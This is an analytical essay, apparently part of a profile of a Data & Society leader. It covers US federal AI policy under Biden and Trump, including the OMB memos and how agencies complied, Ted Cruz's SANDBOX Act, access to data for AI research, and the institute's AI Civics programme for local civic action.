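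Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) called the continuity more striking than the differences, though it treated public disclosure of waivers as new when the 2024 memo had already required it. In the Lawfare article *New White House AI Policies Introduce Government by AI* (2025), the law fellow Kevin Frazier saw a shift from agencies experimenting with AI to using it by default. Friedler and Selbst agreed with Brookings about the structure but thought the cuts had weakened protection for individuals. Friedler had contributed to the Biden memo and may have been inclined to stress its legacy.

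Brookings is right about most of what agencies must do, and Frazier is right about the goals they are supposed to pursue. But for someone refused a benefit, losing the notice matters more than either point. Friedler and Selbst (2025) warned in *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* that people could lose services because of an AI fraud finding without knowing enough to contest it. The refused claimant can still appeal, but she may not know to ask whether software misread her irregular earnings. In her remarks to the FTC, Haven had stressed people's ability to challenge decisions, and by that standard removing the notice was a serious cut.

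### Whether agencies complied

The first evidence comes from the lists of AI uses that agencies compiled under Biden's memo, which were due after the 2024 election. Friedler and Selbst found a mixed record. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 145 uses affecting rights or safety and had extensions for almost all of them. Where it had done the evaluations, they were thorough. For example, it acknowledged that a model for predicting veterans' suicide risk was performing worse over time and was being updated.

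The Justice Department reported 140 such uses and took no extensions. But for every system in operation whose risks it had to assess, it listed the key risks as "None". It did this even for ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire, although a study the department had funded raised concerns about the technology.

The deadline under Trump's memo passed in April 2026. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Veterans Affairs had now filled in all the compliance fields for its 90 high-impact systems in use, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or stopped everything that fell short. These results are the strongest support for Haven's optimism, because they suggest that a rule against using non-compliant AI can change what agencies do.

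Other agencies did worse. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its own list showed the independent review was unfinished. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two high-impact systems. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no updates and did not respond to FedScoop. Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them by their faces. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days, but the department had known about the deadline for a year.

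Haven was right to worry about agencies' discretion, but they mostly used it in ways other than granting waivers. FedScoop found hardly any waivers. Some agencies avoided the requirements by reclassifying systems as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this with two versions of Microsoft's Copilot, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. This may have been correct, since an office assistant that drafts emails does not decide anyone's benefits. But an outsider who has only a summary of the reasons cannot easily tell whether a system was reclassified on the merits or for convenience.

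Her call for outside monitoring holds up better. Friedler and Selbst could find the Justice Department's "None", and FedScoop could find NASA's unfinished review, because agencies had to publish their lists. But publishing the lists did not make agencies do the work, and neither memo set a penalty for not doing it.

### The missing law

The change of president partly tested Haven's argument for legislation. Congress had required public lists of AI uses in a 2022 law, and the lists survived. Friedler and Selbst think Trump's officials could not drop civil rights altogether because Congress had written them into the AI in Government Act of 2020. Neither law required notice or the right to opt out, and OMB removed both after just over a year.

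Impact assessments and the rule against using non-compliant systems also survived, although Congress had not specified them. Friedler and Selbst attribute this partly to officials who had served under both presidents and partly to agencies' need for some practical instructions. Legislation would still have protected claimants' rights more reliably.

Congress does not appear to have passed the broader law that Haven wanted, with binding protections for people affected by companies' AI as well as the government's. In August 2025, Friedler and Selbst were still suggesting that future state and federal lawmakers start from what the two memos had in common. Soon afterward, Haven opposed a Senate bill, the SANDBOX Act, that would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules.

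## How did her argument turn toward democracy and civic action?

Haven was writing about AI as a threat to democracy before President Trump's second term began. She and Ami Fields-Meyer, a former policy adviser to Vice President Kamala Harris, published "AI's Alarming Trend Toward Illiberalism" in *Foreign Policy* magazine. Illiberal governments may hold elections, but they don't respect limits on their power such as individual rights and independent courts. The reading list *Prepared for Knight Research Network Forum in Miami* dates the article to October 2024. Benton Institute's *How AI Can Undermine Democracy* (2024), an entry in a news digest of 31 October, probably refers to the same article under another headline.

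The op-ed came out in the last weeks of Trump's campaign against Harris, when it was clear he might return to office, but it cannot have been a response to anything he did in 2025.

Haven was already concerned with democracy in her 2020 essay with boyd and in her hopes for the advisory committee. Her expectations about who would exercise democratic control later changed. Until 2024 she mostly asked the federal government to make rules. By late 2025 she was describing a government that had turned away from the public interest, and Data & Society was preparing to teach people how to act locally.

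### Rights and the rule of law

Haven's older complaint that people cannot contest what software decides about them helps explain how ungoverned AI could weaken the rule of law. Under the rule of law, a government follows public rules and must justify what it does to people, in court if necessary. In the invented benefits office, a claimant whose payments stop without explanation has lost part of that protection, even if no official meant any harm.

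The danger is greater if officials do mean harm. An official who wants to cut off critics' benefits normally needs caseworkers, and some may refuse or talk to a journalist. Software can make the same cuts with fewer people. However, governments persecuted people long before software, and a system that keeps good records can leave more evidence of abuse than a caseworker would. AI is therefore better described as making abuse easier to commit and harder to contest, not as making a government illiberal.

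### How the SANDBOX Act would work

In September 2025 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act. A regulatory sandbox lets companies test products under relaxed rules. Hendrix and Lennett (2025) reported in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations* that the bill would put the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in charge. The same office had published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights three years earlier, under Biden.

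Suppose a lender wants to use a model whose decisions it cannot fully explain. Federal rules make lenders tell rejected applicants why they were refused, and the US Chamber of Commerce has asked the government to relax this requirement. Under the bill described by Kraus (2026) in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, the lender could apply for a waiver and explain how it planned to "reasonably mitigate" foreseeable risks. The agency responsible for the rule would decide, and if it refused, the lender could appeal to OSTP, which would have the final say.

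According to *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block*, a statement by the consumer group Public Citizen, which opposes the bill, a waiver would take effect automatically if the agency did not act within 90 days. Each waiver could last two years, and OSTP could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. Each year, OSTP would also send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend, which both houses could approve by simple majority without a filibuster.

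### Is it self-regulation?

Haven and Brian Chen opposed the bill in an op-ed headlined "Ted Cruz's AI Sandbox Enables Dangerous Self-Regulation, Not Innovation", which Data & Society lists on her page. The phrase "dangerous self-regulation" best fits the bill's automatic approvals. If an agency receives 30 applications but has the staff to examine only 20 in 90 days, ten companies could start operating under safeguards they wrote and nobody in government assessed. The agency could refuse those ten applications without reading them, but the companies could then appeal to the White House.

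When an agency examines and approves an application, though, a public authority has accepted the terms. This isn't self-regulation in Haven's usual sense, although it may be bad regulation.

The White House override relates more closely to the concern about illiberalism. The bill covers nearly all federal regulations, including those that Congress ordered agencies to write. An office that answers to the president could suspend them for one company but not its competitor. Someone might object to that even if they think a particular regulation is useless.

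Some of the bill's opponents overlooked its limits. Public Citizen's headline accused Cruz of favouring "corporate immunity", but Kraus points out that the waivers could not remove consumers' existing rights to sue. The waivers also could not override federal statutes or state laws. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons, so waiving the agency's regulation would not clearly free the invented lender from giving them.

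AI Now Institute's *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* groups the bill with measures that block states from regulating AI. This grouping is also hard to reconcile with the bill's text as Kraus describes it. Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025) notes that Cruz left out a ban on state regulation, an idea the Senate had rejected 99 to 1 that July.

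### The case for the bill

Cruz's side also used the word "accountability", Haven's favourite. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* promised simpler regulation "while preserving accountability". In the news report *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the debate focused too much on new AI regulation and ignored the many existing rules that cover algorithms or could come to cover them.

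Haven and Friedler had made a similar point in 2023, when they told Schumer that he did not need to start from scratch. They saw existing law as something to build on, while Thierer worried that it would slow companies down. He is right about some laws, such as the transport regulations Kraus cites, which assume a human driver and make little sense for a driverless car. But a driverless car still needs safety standards, and Kraus faults the bill for not encouraging Congress to adapt old rules rather than scrap them.

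There is little evidence that sandboxes work. Britain's financial regulator launched one for financial technology companies about ten years ago, and many other countries copied it. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) reviews that decade and finds little research on whether they are good policy. The existing research suggests that sandboxes help the companies taking part, but doesn't show whether anyone else benefits from the resulting innovation. That is a weak basis both for ten-year exemptions and for the claim in Chen and Haven's headline that the bill would not produce innovation.

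Sandboxes also don't have to come with deregulation. The European Union's AI Act, which is much stricter than anything in U.S. federal law, required every member state to set one up. The automatic approvals and the White House override are better reasons to oppose Cruz's bill than the fact that it creates a sandbox.

The bill had not passed when Kraus wrote about it in January 2026 and does not appear to have become law since. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

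### Who gets to study AI

Haven also worried about who would be able to find out what AI was doing to people. She discussed this on the podcast Computer Says Maybe, in an episode dated 5 December (Computer Says Maybe, *Who Knows?*, 2025). According to the transcript in HRDAG's *Dr. Megan Price Explores Fact Finding in a Failed State*, she said that American society was turning away from public institutions and from creating public knowledge. She blamed a "tech oligarchy" for the "corporatization of government", and said that parts of the government with a duty to protect the public interest were embracing it.

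More specifically, Haven complained that technology companies influence which questions researchers ask and how they answer them, and that the companies favour numbers from their own products. Someone who studies ChatGPT only through the data it produces will learn only what the platform records. She wanted more ethnography, in which researchers closely observe people in their own surroundings, because it can also show effects on families, communities and the wider economy. She thought the loss of public data made the problem worse.

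The software company's records might show that caseworkers in the benefits office now write letters 30 per cent faster, but not that a claimant gave up after receiving a confident letter that gave the wrong reason. An ethnographer might meet that claimant, but a study of 40 claimants cannot establish whether this happens to one person in ten or one in a thousand. The researcher needs the agency's or the company's data to find that out.

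Haven seems to accept this. On a 2025 conference panel called "AI Governance Under Pressure", she regretted the lack of access to companies' data and the shortage of qualitative studies grounded in affected communities, according to All Tech Is Human's *Responsible Tech Summit Recap*. She also wanted people to check how new AI laws work in practice, including those in the EU, California and Colorado. This is one of her better proposals. Supporters of regulation often stop paying attention once a law passes, and her own hopes for the OMB memo depended on whether agencies obeyed it.

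On the podcast she gave an example of research that could help lawmakers. A Data & Society team was studying people who turn to chatbots for mental health support. When the host brought up a state ban on AI therapy, apparently in Illinois, Haven replied that the ban applied to apps that claim to be therapists, while many more people use general-purpose chatbots. A legislator who looked only at what products claim to do would miss most of the users. She added that good policy work never rests on a single study and that some research leads to no policy recommendation.

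Good evidence doesn't guarantee accountability either. Another guest on the episode, Megan Price, runs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which analyses statistics on political violence. Its researchers found that Guatemala's army had been five to eight times as likely to kill Mayans as non-Mayans in the same region. A court cited this analysis when it convicted the former ruler Efraín Ríos Montt of genocide, but the constitutional court overturned the verdict on a technicality ten days later. Price said that for each possible project, her group now asks whether the truth matters in that situation. It often does in very local settings, where people may still be able to change a policy.

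### AI Civics

Data & Society also chose to work locally. On 9 February 2026 it announced AI Civics, a programme to teach people how to influence the use of AI through civic action. *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026) makes the case for the programme on behalf of the institute, though the announcement also appears on Haven's page.

The institute objects to "AI literacy", the training in AI that schools and employers have rushed to offer. It says that nobody agrees on what the term means or how the training will help people who are struggling to make a living. Anuli Akanegbu, a researcher at the institute, found that government and industry in Atlanta had failed to specify which skills workers needed. She calls this "strategic abstraction" and argues that the vagueness benefits government and industry by shifting responsibility for unemployment onto a mainly Black workforce. Her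 evidence that the training is vague is stronger than her evidence that the vagueness is deliberate.

Literacy and civics are also less opposed than the announcement first suggests. Parents who want to challenge a school's cheating detector need to know that it can accuse innocent pupils, and roughly how often. They also need to know who signed the contract and when it comes up for renewal. Later in the announcement, the institute acknowledges that its workshops will "complement" literacy programmes.

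It says the public asked for a programme like this. In autumn 2025 it ran a series of events with the New York Public Library, including a discussion on AI accountability that Haven hosted on 29 October, according to the Social Science Research Council. Audience members said they were anxious about children's homework and their own jobs. Even those who used AI were uneasy about its hidden downsides, and many wanted practical ways to act together. But people who attend a public event about AI are probably more interested in civic action than most, so their comments are better evidence that the programme will find participants than that the wider public wants it.

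The programme is looking for partners until 2029. Data & Society's *AI Civics* names the Digital Public Library of America as the first partner and says the money came from Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations. Haven and boyd asked foundations for this kind of spending in 2020.

### How far local action can reach

The announcement cites workers who bargain collectively over AI, activists who use local permits to influence data centre construction, and parents and students who press schools to change what they buy. These groups can affect how people encounter AI, but they have much less influence over frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

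In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won a national contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI. But the contract did not settle whether companies could train AI on the writers' scripts, and it placed no obligations on OpenAI or its competitors, because bargaining binds employers.

Procurement has a similar limit. Suppose a school district pays $400,000 a year for an AI tutor. It can insist that the supplier delete pupils' data and let teachers switch the tutor off. If hundreds of districts make the same demands, the supplier may change the product for everyone. But the districts would still be unlikely to influence how a developer tests its next model for dangerous abilities, or whether it trains the model at all.

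Permits come closest, because frontier developers have to build enormous data centres somewhere. A county can delay a project or demand concessions on noise and water. If it refuses a permit, the developer can look for another county that wants the tax revenue. Many counties acting together could slow construction, but they would control only where and how fast companies build, not how those companies use the computers. Even the effect on household electricity bills, which the announcement mentions, depends largely on state regulators.

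The institute says it wants democratic power over the institutions that create AI, but on its programme page it sets a narrower goal for the coalition it is building: influencing local decisions. In 2023 Haven complained that a few companies were choosing AI's direction for everyone, and local decisions leave most of that choice with those companies.

States have more power over frontier developers. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest ones to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Trump has since ordered federal agencies to curb state AI laws that he considers a threat to innovation. People who learn to organise over a school contract or a data centre could campaign to defend laws like California's, but the AI Civics announcement does not explain how local organising would lead to that.
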